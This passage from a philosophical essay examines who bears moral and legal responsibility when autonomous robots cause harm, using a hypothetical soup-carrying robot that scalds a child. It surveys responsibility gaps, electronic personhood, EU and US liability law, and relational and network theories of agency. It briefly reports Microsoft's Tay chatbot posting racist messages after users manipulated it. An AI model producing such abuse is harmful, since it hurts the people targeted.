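*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes this "problem of many hands" from a responsibility gap. With many hands, several people are to blame and it is hard to find out how much each contributed, whereas in a gap nobody is to blame, so further investigation would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and one operator had learned to ignore the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages. Many people could have acted differently, so there was blame to assign.

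De Jong's cases come closer to a gap if the faults are small. Suppose the owner was slightly impatient, a tester slightly hasty and the operator distracted for a moment. Their combined blame may seem too little when a child has been badly burned. But this also happens without robots. A moment's inattention can kill someone on the road, and people do not usually conclude that some of the blame is missing.

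Some philosophers would assign the remaining responsibility to the robot as part of a hybrid agent, a collective of humans and machines that is itself responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä object in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either. This seems right, because deserving a tenth of the blame requires the same capacities as deserving all of it. They also note that treating the humans as a group may not help, because if no individual had the necessary knowledge and control, the group may not have had them either.

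### Gunkel's critique of the instrumental theory

The philosopher David Gunkel uses the gap to question the instrumental theory. As de Jong notes, he thinks three developments challenge the theory: autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots. He follows Marx in arguing that autonomous machines replace the person who used the tool. Learning machines do things their makers did not plan. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its creators said the team had no idea what moves it would come up with. That year, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of going online. Microsoft first blamed users who had set out to corrupt the chatbot, and later apologised for failing to anticipate them.

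Gunkel finds the apology unsatisfying because Microsoft took responsibility only for failing to foresee the messages, not for the messages themselves. But a company that lets a chatbot learn from strangers on the internet should expect some of them to teach it abuse, so that failure may be what Microsoft was responsible for. AlphaGo's play is a better example of behaviour that its makers did not predict, though it harmed nobody.

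Social robots also strain the theory, because people who become attached to one may feel that they owe it something. Gunkel's example is Jibo, a home robot that its makers advertised in 2014 as something between a family's possessions and the family itself. As with Prescott's companions, that feeling does not affect who must answer for a burn the robot causes.

Gunkel compares three responses. The first, which he calls "instrumentalism 2.0", is to apply the instrumental theory strictly, as Bryson does. This keeps responsibility with humans, but it might discourage companies from developing learning machines. Gunkel admits that this could be good, as with the testing of new drugs. He also worries about how commanding a class of servants would affect people, who may become attached to them.

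Supporters of *machine ethics* would build moral constraints into robots and treat them as at least partly answerable. Gunkel draws here on computer scientist Terry Winograd's warning about clerks who apply rules without caring about the result. A robot might follow every rule about hot liquids and still carry soup over a sleeping child because no rule covered that case.

*Hybrid responsibility* spreads responsibility across a network of people and things, as in Hanson's theory. Somebody must still decide how much responsibility each person or thing bears, and people can use the network to shift blame. Gunkel recalls that low-level defendants at Nuremberg blamed their superiors' orders, while senior American officials blamed a few soldiers for the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison.

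Gunkel does not recommend any of the three options, and holds people responsible for whichever they choose. But some seem to have worse drawbacks than others. If strict instrumentalism delayed the sale of soup-carrying robots by a year, most parents could accept the delay. A hybrid arrangement that let everyone blame somebody else would fail at its only purpose, which is to settle who answers for the harm.

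### Responsibility without control

The strongest counterexample to step 1 in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that someone can be responsible for an event they could not control if they helped cause it, decided freely, and knew or should have known what might happen. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon meets these conditions. So does the owner of a self-driving car, because the kinds of accidents such cars have are familiar.

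The example shows that a lack of control does not always excuse someone, but the conditions for responsibility are too easy to meet if being responsible means deserving blame. A careful motorist knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists and chooses to drive anyway, yet if a cyclist swerves in front of her without warning, most people would call the collision an accident. The driver with epilepsy also knew the risk, but she seems blameworthy because it was too high. One possible reply is that the chapter counts anyone who is a legitimate *candidate* for punishment as responsible, whether or not punishment follows. The chapter also accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

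Champagne defends the gap with a stricter sense of autonomy. He argues that a robot cuts the causal link to its makers only if it decides for itself roughly as an adult human does. Its makers could then no more limit its conduct than parents can limit their grown-up children's. He compares such a robot to the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys that can change direction if they like.

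On this definition there is no gap yet, since Champagne says nobody has built a robot that makes its own decisions. The definition also excludes Matthias's lift, which is unpredictable but has no free will. Champagne is also mistaken if he thinks people can limit only what they can predict. The lift cannot leave its shaft, whatever it learns. Engineers could likewise cap the speed of the soup robot's arm without knowing which path it would take across the kitchen.

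More than blame may also be missing after a robot does harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain to one another what happened. In the soup case, a court might find the maker negligent even though no engineer could tell the parents why the robot took that path. Active responsibility concerns duties before anything goes wrong, and it would be missing if the operator had never learned when to step in.

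### The wish to punish

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, separates compensation from punishment. Legislators can ensure that people harmed by robots are compensated by making someone pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. But punishment is fair only if someone intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher cites experiments that suggest people want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their blame. He expects that as robots cause more harm, people will more often want to punish someone when no one can fairly be punished, and he calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*.

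A retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, could reply that nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this but expects trouble when people's desire to punish is frustrated. The public may look for scapegoats or lose trust in courts that punish nobody, and a company might design a robot that attracts blame in the company's place.

One proposed remedy is to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for atrocities by soldiers with whom he had reportedly lost contact. De Jong sees a dilemma, because a strict rule may punish a manager for a crash that almost no one could have foreseen, while a looser one may again leave too little blame for the harm.

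Consent might make a strict rule fairer. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous robot will do. This person would gain the social prestige of an office and in return give up some of their freedom, without being able to predict what the robot would do. They would need no causal link to the robot's actions beyond the agreement. Volvo, Google and Mercedes made a comparable promise when they announced, as De Jong notes, that they would accept full responsibility if one of their autonomous cars caused a collision.

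A promise like this can create a duty to pay and apologise, but it probably cannot create guilt. If a mother promised to go to prison for any crime her son committed next year, a court that jailed her for his crime would be punishing an innocent woman. The proposal is more attractive as a way to encourage the signatory to take care beforehand. A director who had agreed to answer for every soup-carrying robot would have good reason to check the next update before its release.

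Oimann and Tollon connect such disagreements to a dispute that goes back to a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson. On one view, facts about a person's control and knowledge determine whether they are responsible, and resentment is at best a guide to those facts. On the other, the practice of resenting and forgiving determines who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and also believed in a responsibility gap, which makes sense because the gap is supposed to lie between people's wish to blame and independent facts about who deserves it. But the second view does not entirely remove the difficulty, because its supporters usually add that resentment must be fitting. The parents could still wonder whether it was fitting to resent a director who had only signed a form.

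### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks they should not worry people much. As Champagne presents Königs's view, anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm would still be to blame, so gaps could appear only where everyone had behaved well. Champagne objects that this is like admitting that a calamity has happened but denying that it is bad. Holding people responsible is valuable because it deters harm, Champagne argues, so being unable to do so must be a loss.

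This shows at most that a gap is bad in one respect. Königs could agree and still think the loss is small compared with the harm that careful use of robots prevents.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can achieve two purposes of blame in other ways. An engineer can sometimes prevent a repetition by correcting the program, and mourners at a funeral affirm the dead person's worth without accusing anyone. After the burn, the maker could slow down all its robots and visit the child in hospital, even if nobody at the company was guilty. But repairs cost money, and a company needs a reason to make them. Champagne's point about deterrence is strongest here, although a duty to pay damages could supply that reason without any blame.

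### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution did not change the law.

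Legal personality for robots would resemble that of companies, which can own property and defend lawsuits without having feelings. But a robot has no money, so its maker or owner would have to fund it, and the new status would create no new source of compensation. Victims might even receive less if they could claim only from the robot's own fund.

In 2018 more than 150 specialists opposed the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. The Commission never put the proposal into legislation. An expert group advising it concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could answer for the harm. The Parliament agreed in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI.

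The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that rule out legal personhood for AI. Utah's law also forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in animals, plants and bodies of water. These laws prevent a robot from being a defendant, but they do not establish which human should be one. They also leave open the moral question of whether a robot is an agent, since a legislature can deny something legal personhood without deciding that.

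### Software as a product

The European Union has instead extended the law on defective products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985, explicitly classes software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It will cover products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to earlier products.

Under the new directive, a manufacturer must pay for injuries if its product lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Several provisions suit robots that learn or receive updates:

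- When judging whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale.
- A manufacturer cannot rely on the product's having been safe when first sold if the defect came from software or an update under the manufacturer's control. The same is true if the manufacturer failed to supply an update that safety required.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

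The manufacturer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, though member states may restrict this defence. This is the directive's closest equivalent to Matthias's argument, but it is much narrower. The manufacturer would have to show that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that one particular movement was unpredictable.

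Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a robot's maker can argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would do.

### The driver of a driverless car

In February 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Google that it would interpret the "driver" of the company's proposed car as the self-driving system, not any of the people inside. Gunkel treats the letter as evidence that the instrumental theory has limits. But the agency was interpreting federal standards for vehicle equipment, which were written for vehicles with someone at the controls, and it did not suggest that a computer could be penalized.

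Traffic offences are mainly a matter for the states, which differ on who counts as the operator of a driverless car. In Florida, it is the automated driving system while it is engaged. A 2017 Texas law treats the system's owner as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. Florida's wording fits the agent view and Texas's fits the tool view, but neither state expects the machine itself to answer a charge.

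When police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket and could only report the violation to the company. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed police in the state to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also issues the permits that such companies need.

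Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat will be immune from offences that concern how the car drives itself, and an authorised company will answer to the regulator for how the car drives. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

A person supervising a robot can still be prosecuted when it does harm. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of safety drivers. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There was someone to blame in this case, but the punishment may not have matched how the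 investigators divided the fault.

### The scalded child in law

If the soup-carrying robot went on sale in the European Union in 2027, the child's parents could claim compensation from the maker, arguing that a home robot should not speed up with a hot pan near a child. The maker would struggle to argue that an order to hurry was an unforeseeable use. If last month's update had raised the arm's speed, the maker could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when the owner bought it. Any fault on the owner's part would not reduce what the maker owed the child, though national law might let the maker recover some of the money from the owner.

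Claims against the owner and the operator would depend on national rules about negligence. A court would consider whether a reasonable person would have told the robot to hurry with a child in the room, and whether the operator had a duty to watch. If the operator was monitoring thirty kitchens rather than one, the fault may lie with whoever arranged the work. If the operator was careless, the employer would usually have to pay. Legislators could settle such duties in advance, as Germany did in 2021 for cars with autonomous driving functions. These cars need a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car and approve its manoeuvres from a distance.

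In California, the parents could sue the maker and the owner, and neither could use the defense that the robot had acted on its own. Both could still deny that they were at fault or that the robot was defective.

The parents might receive nothing if the robot was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect and nobody had been careless. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with this possibility for automated cars by making the insurer pay the victims of an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault. The European Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance for robots in a 2017 resolution, but the European Union has not introduced it for household robots.

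## Frameworks that place agency in networks and relations

To compensate the scalded child, a court must find a person, company or insurer that has to pay. Several philosophers and sociologists think this search starts by wrongly dividing the kitchen into people who act and things they use. They regard robots as one kind of non-human agency, alongside animals, institutions and even doors. Some of them study networks to explain how people and things produce an action together, while others study relationships, mainly to work out how people should treat robots.

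### Actor-network theory

Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory in the 1980s. Its unit of analysis is the network of people, objects and institutions that together make something happen. Anything, human or not, that can act in such a network is an *actant*. The founders held that researchers should describe all actants in the same terms, which they called the principle of symmetry.

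Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, recounts one of Latour's examples. A town wants cars to keep below 30 miles per hour in a residential street. It can station a police officer there to wave drivers down, put up a sign, or build a speed bump that forces them to slow down. The officer and the bump carry out the same "programme of action", which engineers have built into the bump. Latour thought that objects do much to keep people moral. When a driver buckles up because a dashboard light is flashing, the car, its engineers and the police have all contributed, and saying that the driver did it picks out one part of the network.

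On this theory, the home robot and the pan are both actants. A researcher would trace how the two came to be crossing the kitchen together, noting that the pan had no lid, the update had changed the robot's pace and the operator's screen did not show the child. For designers, this means that a lidded pan or a gate across the kitchen door could provide some of the protection they might otherwise leave to a rule in the robot's software about waiting for children.

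Symmetry becomes a problem when we ask who is to blame. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues quote Latour's claim that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants must share responsibility. If he meant moral responsibility, the pan is partly responsible too, and Giere's objection to Hanson applies again. The sociologist Matthias Wieser offers a milder reading, in which the agency of things is their power to resist and make a difference, which doesn't imply intention. This reading seems better, but it turns the theory into a method for describing causes, and even a complete description of the kitchen would not settle who deserves blame.

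### Technological mediation

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek builds on Latour but rejects the symmetry between people and things. He holds that technology mediates people's relation to the world by shaping both how they perceive and interpret it and what they do in it. *Not Relational Enough?* (Puzio, 2024) summarises his best-known example, the ultrasound scan during pregnancy. By presenting the fetus as a patient whose health can be good or bad, the scan helps create a situation in which the parents have to decide about an abortion. Verbeek concludes that moral agency is "hybrid" and arises only in relations between people and things.

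On this view, a robot is a mediator. Someone who carries a hot pan feels its weight and heat and looks where they are going. An owner who sends a robot instead does none of this and mainly notices that dinner is late, so telling the robot to hurry seems harmless. Verbeek holds that designers have a great deal of responsibility because their products shape people's perceptions and choices in this way. A designer who agreed with him could make the robot reply "There is a child in front of me" before it sped up, so that the owner would learn a fact the robot had made easy to miss.

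Fritz and colleagues think that Verbeek describes the interaction between people and computers well, but that his account of agency is circular. If intention, freedom and moral agency all emerge from the interaction, no individual brings them to it, and nobody can trace responsibility to a particular person. They argue that human freedom has to come first, because interactions with machines begin with people who reflect and decide.

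Verbeek does say that people remain responsible, and a defender can add that an influenced choice is still a choice. The parents decide after seeing the scan, and the owner could have said "carefully" instead of "hurry". This reply works if Verbeek means only that technology affects how people use an ability they already have, but not if he makes the stronger claim that they have no such ability outside the interaction. His statement that humans do not "have" moral agency suggests the stronger claim, but his remarks about designers need only the weaker one, and the soup case does not require the stronger one either.

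### The objection to calling machines agents

Fritz and colleagues extend their criticism to everyone who calls machines agents, including Floridi and Sanders and, more mildly, Johnson. They list eight candidates for responsibility when a system based on machine learning harms someone: the system itself, its users, the managers who chose it, their organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithm. Choosing among these is already hard, and calling the system a moral agent that cannot be responsible does not make it easier. It may also let the responsible person off too early. Fritz and colleagues point out that nobody calls an avalanche or a roof tile moral, however many people it injures. They would keep the word "agent" for human beings and call a machine a "factor" or a "cause".

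The label isn't needed to withdraw a harmful machine, any more than it is to recall a faulty kettle. In one of their own cases, Amazon shut down an applicant-rating program that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

The claim that the label is *dangerous* has less support. Fritz and colleagues argue from the meaning of the words, but it would take experiments to show whether people blame a company less after hearing its robot described as an agent. A company could evade blame just as well by calling the burn a freak accident. Their advice still seems sensible for accident reports, where a sentence such as "the robot decided to speed up" can easily replace one about the engineer who set the speed.

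### Moral factors

Brey had already proposed replacing the word "agent". He judges a concept by whether it highlights something important without hiding something else important. Calling a speed bump an agent highlights how much objects influence conduct, but it hides that people act for reasons. The bump slows cars because designers and traffic authorities intend it to, but it has no intentions of its own. People can also argue with a police officer, but they can only build, alter or remove a bump.

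His alternative, *structural ethics*, analyses whole arrangements of people and things. It supplements ordinary "individual ethics", which deals with what people decide and do. Its practitioners work out how an arrangement produces its results, judge whether the arrangement is good and recommend changes. For instance, to find out whether a surveillance system protects privacy, they would examine the cameras and software, the operators' training and rules, and the room where the operators watch the screens.

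Anything in the arrangement that helps to determine a moral outcome, or someone's moral conduct, is a *moral factor*. Brey classifies these factors in three ways:

- A factor is *positive* if it helps people uphold a given moral principle and *negative* if it works against that principle.
- It is *intentional* if somebody meant it to have this effect and *accidental* otherwise. A speed bump and a pothole may slow cars down equally, but only the bump is an intentional factor.
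- It is *outcome-oriented* if it contributes to a result, such as an injury, and *behaviour-oriented* if it influences what somebody does, as the seat-belt light does.

Under the principle that guests should not come to harm, the robot's response to "hurry" is a negative, accidental and outcome-oriented factor. It is accidental because the engineers wanted quick service, not burns. An alarm that alerted the operator to a child near a hot pan would be positive, intentional and behaviour-oriented. A thick rug that happened to slow the robot down would be positive but accidental, and the owner might roll it up without knowing what it had prevented. Once the designer has listed such factors, they can use individual ethics to determine which people should have changed which factor. Brey assigns responsibility only to human beings.

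The category is very broad, and it also includes the child's visit and the soup. But the aim is to improve the arrangement, so the factors can be ranked by how practical they are to change. Nobody wants to ban visitors, while a speed limit for carrying hot liquids has few drawbacks. Brey's method is therefore more useful to a designer than Latour's, and it does not justify blaming the pan.

Robots controlled by language models make it harder to maintain Brey's contrast between people, whom others can persuade, and things, which they can only alter. An owner can tell such a robot why it should slow down, and it may then do so. Brey allowed for something like this when he suggested the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can explain its moral decisions and take in criticism but lacks free will and cannot feel blame. It is unclear whether an owner who gives the robot a reason is persuading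 it or just operating it by voice. Whether the robot will still slow down the next day matters more for the child's safety.

### Mediation and co-agency in 2026

Verbeek asks how technology mediates between people and the world, while Han (2026), in *Can Interactive Mediation Serve as a Method in Robot Ethics?*, asks how ordinary objects could mediate between a robot and the world. Roboticists who want a robot to behave well usually program norms into it or let it learn them from experience. Han proposes changing its surroundings as well. For example, a speed bump for robots might be a physical ridge, a painted pattern or a digital tag on a map. When the robot detects it, the robot's software lowers its speed limit and the robot slows down. The robot needs a stable cycle of perceiving and acting and a way to convert features of objects into limits on its movement, but it does not need free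 will or any understanding of why it should slow down.

A tag on the handle of a soup pan could limit the speed of any robot that picked up the pan. The owner could attach the tag without changing the manufacturer's code, and it would keep working after each monthly update as long as the new software still recognised it.

Han considers the objection that an object cannot carry a genuine moral norm, and replies that an object can do the same job as a norm by turning a requirement into a limit on action. That is enough for the purpose, since a child is equally safe whether the robot slows down out of concern or because of a tag. However, Han's argument is conceptual and shows at most that the method could work. Han accepts that its success depends on engineering and context, and a robot will miss a tag covered by steam or a tea towel.

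Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, return to actor-network theory. Their example is a wristband, not a robot, but they intend their conclusions to cover automated systems in health care generally. In a case they constructed from current clinical observations, a boy named Noah began washing his hands carefully during the COVID-19 pandemic and developed a compulsion. His wristband measures skin conductance and heart rate and gives him a gentle signal when his stress rises, so he can use what he has learned in therapy. His washing has become almost automatic, while the device may adjust its own thresholds as it learns, so the usual contrast between a free human and a determined machine fits the case badly. Kropp and Renner call the jointly produced action *co-agency* and argue that responsibility for it arises in the whole network rather than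 belonging to separate actors.

The objection by Fritz and colleagues applies here too, because parents whose child has been hurt need to know whom to approach. Kropp and Renner partly answer it themselves. They write that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, and that an AI is never among those who authorise its introduction into an organisation. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that responsibility does not belong to separate actors, since those who authorise a device are separate actors.

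Their analysis is more helpful about prevention. They observe that responsibility fragments when participants in a network know too little about one another. The operator may not have known that guests were coming, and the owner may not have known about the update. Whoever puts the robot into a home could reduce this ignorance by arranging for the owner to announce visitors and the maker to announce changes in speed.

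### The relational approach to moral standing

Network theorists ask how robots take part in actions, whereas Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, the main advocates of the relational approach, started by asking whether people can owe a robot anything. Most philosophers answer that question by giving moral standing to whatever has a certain property, such as consciousness or sentience. Gunkel objects that philosophers disagree about what consciousness is, and that nobody can observe it directly in anyone else. He and Coeckelbergh draw on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who wrote about the ethical demand people face when they encounter another person. The two argue that in everyday life people respond to others first and attribute properties to them afterwards.

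The unit of analysis is therefore the encounter or relationship, and what a robot is can vary from one home to the next. Puzio describes owners of the robot dog AIBO holding funerals for their pets when the manufacturer stopped making spare parts. Soldiers have mourned military robots they knew were machines, and have risked their lives to protect them.

Under this approach, the family in the soup case may have reason to hesitate before scrapping the robot afterwards if they have lived with it for years. It would not follow that the robot was an agent or deserved blame.

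Coeckelbergh's work on anthropomorphism has more to offer designers. *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) asks how people should understand robots that resemble them, and leaves moral status aside. He rejects both "naïve instrumentalism", which reduces robots to tools, and "uncritical posthumanism", which means welcoming them as others without considering that people make them. In his view, robots are part of human culture from the start and affect what things mean to people. For example, an owner who gives a household robot a woman's name makes it a kind of companion and reinforces the idea that women serve. He adds that robots involve relations of power, since a company may use them to collect data or influence what people buy.

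A designer could apply this to the soup carrier by asking what its name, voice and manners lead guests to expect. If it greets them like an attentive waiter, the parents may let their child play closer to it than to a trolley carrying a hot pan. Coeckelbergh concedes that designers never fully control such meanings, and that a gesture meant as friendly can suddenly seem hostile. The maker therefore has reason to watch how families behave around the robot, and to watch again after any update that changes its voice.

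### Müller's pencils

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, reconstructs the relational case for the moral standing of robots as a short argument:

1. If people feel responsible for something, it has moral status.
2. People feel responsible for robots.
3. Robots therefore have moral status.

Müller accepts that the second step is often true and attacks the first. He likes nice pencils and expects other people to treat them with care, so by the same reasoning pencils would have moral status, which he finds close to absurd. Requiring that people endorse their feeling on reflection, or that a whole society share it, does not solve the problem. A society of pencil-worshippers may ask visitors to respect its customs, but it cannot expect them to conclude that pencils are moral patients. More disturbingly, a society that decided red-haired women had no moral status would be wrong, but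 someone who thinks that attitudes create moral status cannot explain why.

Gunkel has answered the general charge of relativism with an idea from the rhetorician Robert Scott, who held that relativism still leaves people with standards, which they must set together and keep renewing. This may describe how communities come to have standards, but it does not help the red-haired women if the community has set its standards without them.

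A better reply is that Müller's first step misrepresents Levinas. For Levinas, the demand another person makes does not depend on whether anyone likes that person, so it would hold even in a society that ignored it, and a fondness for pencils would not create such a demand. But then the relational theorist has to explain why red-haired women make this demand and pencils do not. Any explanation seems to mention something about the women themselves, such as their ability to suffer or speak for themselves, which brings back the properties the approach was supposed to replace.

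Gunkel also argues that nobody can observe consciousness in others. Müller agrees that there is no proper scientific test for it, but replies that not knowing whether a being has moral status does not give people the power to confer it. Researchers who want to know whether fish feel pain study their behaviour and inner structure, and he thinks the same methods would suit robots. He makes a similar point against John Danaher's proposal to grant a robot the same moral status as any being whose behaviour it roughly matches. Behaviour may be good evidence of moral status, he argues, but a company can design a robot to give the impression that it has moral status.

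Müller partly agrees with the relational approach. Stepping on someone's teddy bear is wrong, he argues, because it wrongs the person who cares about it, and this gives the bear what he calls *derived* moral status. A technician who wiped the soup robot's memory without asking would likewise wrong a family that had grown fond of it. Derived status explains the AIBO funerals and the grieving soldiers without making any robot a moral patient.

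### The eco-relational approach

Puzio thinks Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are not relational enough, because they still picture a separate person who meets a separate robot and projects human properties onto it. The "eco" in her *eco-relational* approach comes from the Greek word for house, and she wants ethics to cover the whole household of humans, animals and machines from the start. She describes properties as activities that each being carries out with its own body in its own surroundings. Birds, for example, use mental maps to find their feeding places, and a dolphin can be intelligent without being able to use a computer. Human intelligence also relies on computers, so in her view no human property is purely human.

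Puzio's unit of analysis is the joint activity, which she calls a *hybrid action*. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon and the machine adapt to each other, the team communicates differently, and new operations become possible for the first time. Puzio infers that robots have a non-human form of agency. The surgical example gives this only limited support, because a surgeon often controls the robot from a console, so the robot changes how the surgeon works without necessarily taking any initiative. The soup-carrying robot, which chooses its own path, would be a better example.

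Her approach would lead a designer to study what the household does with the robot over several months, because a test of the robot alone would miss changes in how people behave around it. For example, adults may stop watching hot pans once they no longer carry them, and a child may discover that making the robot swerve is fun.

Puzio herself raises the hardest question for the approach, which is who can decide, act responsibly and answer for what happens if people exist only through their relations. She accepts that ethics cannot rest on relations alone, notes that law and politics depend on distinctions between humans and other entities, and leaves the problem to further research. One possible solution is to explain how the spill came about through relations but still assign duties to individual people. This would resemble Brey's combination of structural and individual ethics, with more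 attention to how living with machines changes people.

### Degrees of social interaction

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, takes the interaction itself as her unit of analysis and grades it by how the participants carry out its component processes. Each participant can carry out a component fully or simulate it in one of five ways, which she calls approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. In an interaction with four components, one participant could have 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 profiles. A robot is a partner that carries out some parts of the interaction fully and simulates others, so it makes little sense to ask simply whether the interaction is social. Seibt also denies that people who interact socially with robots are making believe, so on her view an owner who says "hurry" to a robot is really giving an order.

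Serving soup to guests involves noticing who is in the way, warning them, checking that they have moved and setting the pan down. Suppose a robot says "Excuse me, hot soup" and keeps going. It displays a warning, but a person who says those words also checks whether the other person has heard, and bystanders will assume that the robot does too. A designer using Seibt's scheme would notice the missing check and either add it or remove the polite phrase.

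A critic can object that the scheme classifies interactions without specifying which grade is good enough, and that 1,296 profiles are too many for anyone to use. Defenders can answer that nobody has to survey them all, because people can decide, for a given task, which components a robot must carry out fully and which it may simulate. The scheme grades a robot's capacities as a partner, but it does not settle what people owe the robot or who should be held responsible for the burn.

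### The comparison with animals

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the MIT Media Lab, suggests comparing robots with animals more often than with humans. According to Puzio, Darling points out that many animals have abilities humans lack, and she expects people to do best when they work with robots as they have with animals. Some autistic people who had not spoken to their therapists for years began to interact with a robot. In this framework, the unit of analysis is the working partnership, and the robot is a helper with its own skills and limitations.

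The comparison with animals fits the question of agency well because an ox acts on its own and can injure a bystander, but hardly anyone today would put it on trial. Medieval courts did try animals, which Darling treats as a warning to those who would hold robots to account. She also describes ancient laws under which the owner of an ox that gored someone owed more if he already knew it was dangerous. Under such a rule, the liability of a kitchen robot's owner would depend on whether the robot had spilled before. The rule would be stricter for the maker, who can learn about spills from every home that has one of its robots, while the owner of an ox knew only his own animal.

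Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that comparing robots to animals is misleading on moral status, on legal liability and on how the treatment of robots affects people. Animals can suffer and robots, as far as anyone knows, cannot. People also design robots in detail, whereas they can only breed and train animals. Darling can reply that she uses the comparison to widen people's ideas about robots and does not claim that the two are alike in every respect. This is fair, but it means that each lesson needs a separate justification. The rule about known danger still holds, because it depends on what the owner knew and would apply equally to a loose roof tile. The argument that people should be kind to robots because they should be kind to dogs would fail, since most people think cruelty to dogs is wrong chiefly because dogs feel pain.

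### Rites in place of rights

The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler draw on Confucian ethics, which focuses on roles within relationships and in which people become good by carrying out their roles towards parents, guests, friends and rulers. *Rites* are the shared forms of conduct that belong to these roles, from funerals to everyday courtesy. Kim and Strudler argue that people should regard robots as bearers of rites and should not grant them rights. They think rights encourage people to see one another as opponents with competing claims, while role obligations encourage teamwork. To bear rites, a robot would need AI that could imitate the human ability to recognise a joint activity and play a part in it.

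This theory covers both how robots should act and how people should treat them. A robot serving guests in someone's home should put their safety before the host's impatience, and its designer should build it to do so. If a child is scalded, a good host who sent the robot among the guests looks after the child and apologises without waiting to find out whose fault it was. Kim and Strudler also think that people should treat robots with some respect, because robots imitate human beings and people who abuse them degrade themselves. This claim is about human character and does not imply that the robot can be wronged or blamed.

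Confucius himself raises a strong objection in the *Analects*. He complains that people call feeding their parents filial piety, although they feed their dogs and horses too, and asks what the difference is without reverence. A robot that bows to the guests and waits for the child feels no reverence, so by this standard it only imitates a rite.

Kim and Strudler could accept this and still defend their proposal, since they ask only that robots imitate the relevant human capacity. The rite might then matter mainly for its effect on the people who take part. A household where everyone, including the robot, pauses with hot food until the children have sat down would teach those children to wait. But this defence makes the robot more like a prop in a human ceremony than a participant, and the host and the maker are still obliged to keep the ceremony safe.

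## Can norms for robots be derived from human conduct?

A family that keeps hot food away from the table until the children have sat down already has a norm, and an obvious way to give a robot norms is to copy the ones that careful people follow. An engineer could watch experienced waiters, notice that they stop when a child is in the way, and build a robot that stops too. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

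1. Competent people do A in situation S.
2. A is right for them because of reason R.
3. R also holds for a robot in S.
4. A robot in S should therefore do A.

In the soup case, A is waiting tables and S is having a child within reach of a hot pan. R is that hot soup burns children and that a child may move without warning. This reason is about soup and children, not waiters, so it also holds for the robot and the argument works. Many everyday norms transfer as easily, but others don't transfer, either because nobody has established the second premise or because the third is false.

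### From what people do to what they should do

The first premise only describes behaviour. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that we cannot infer what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. If most adults in a hurry carry hot pans past children, a robot that did the same would be behaving normally, but not necessarily well.

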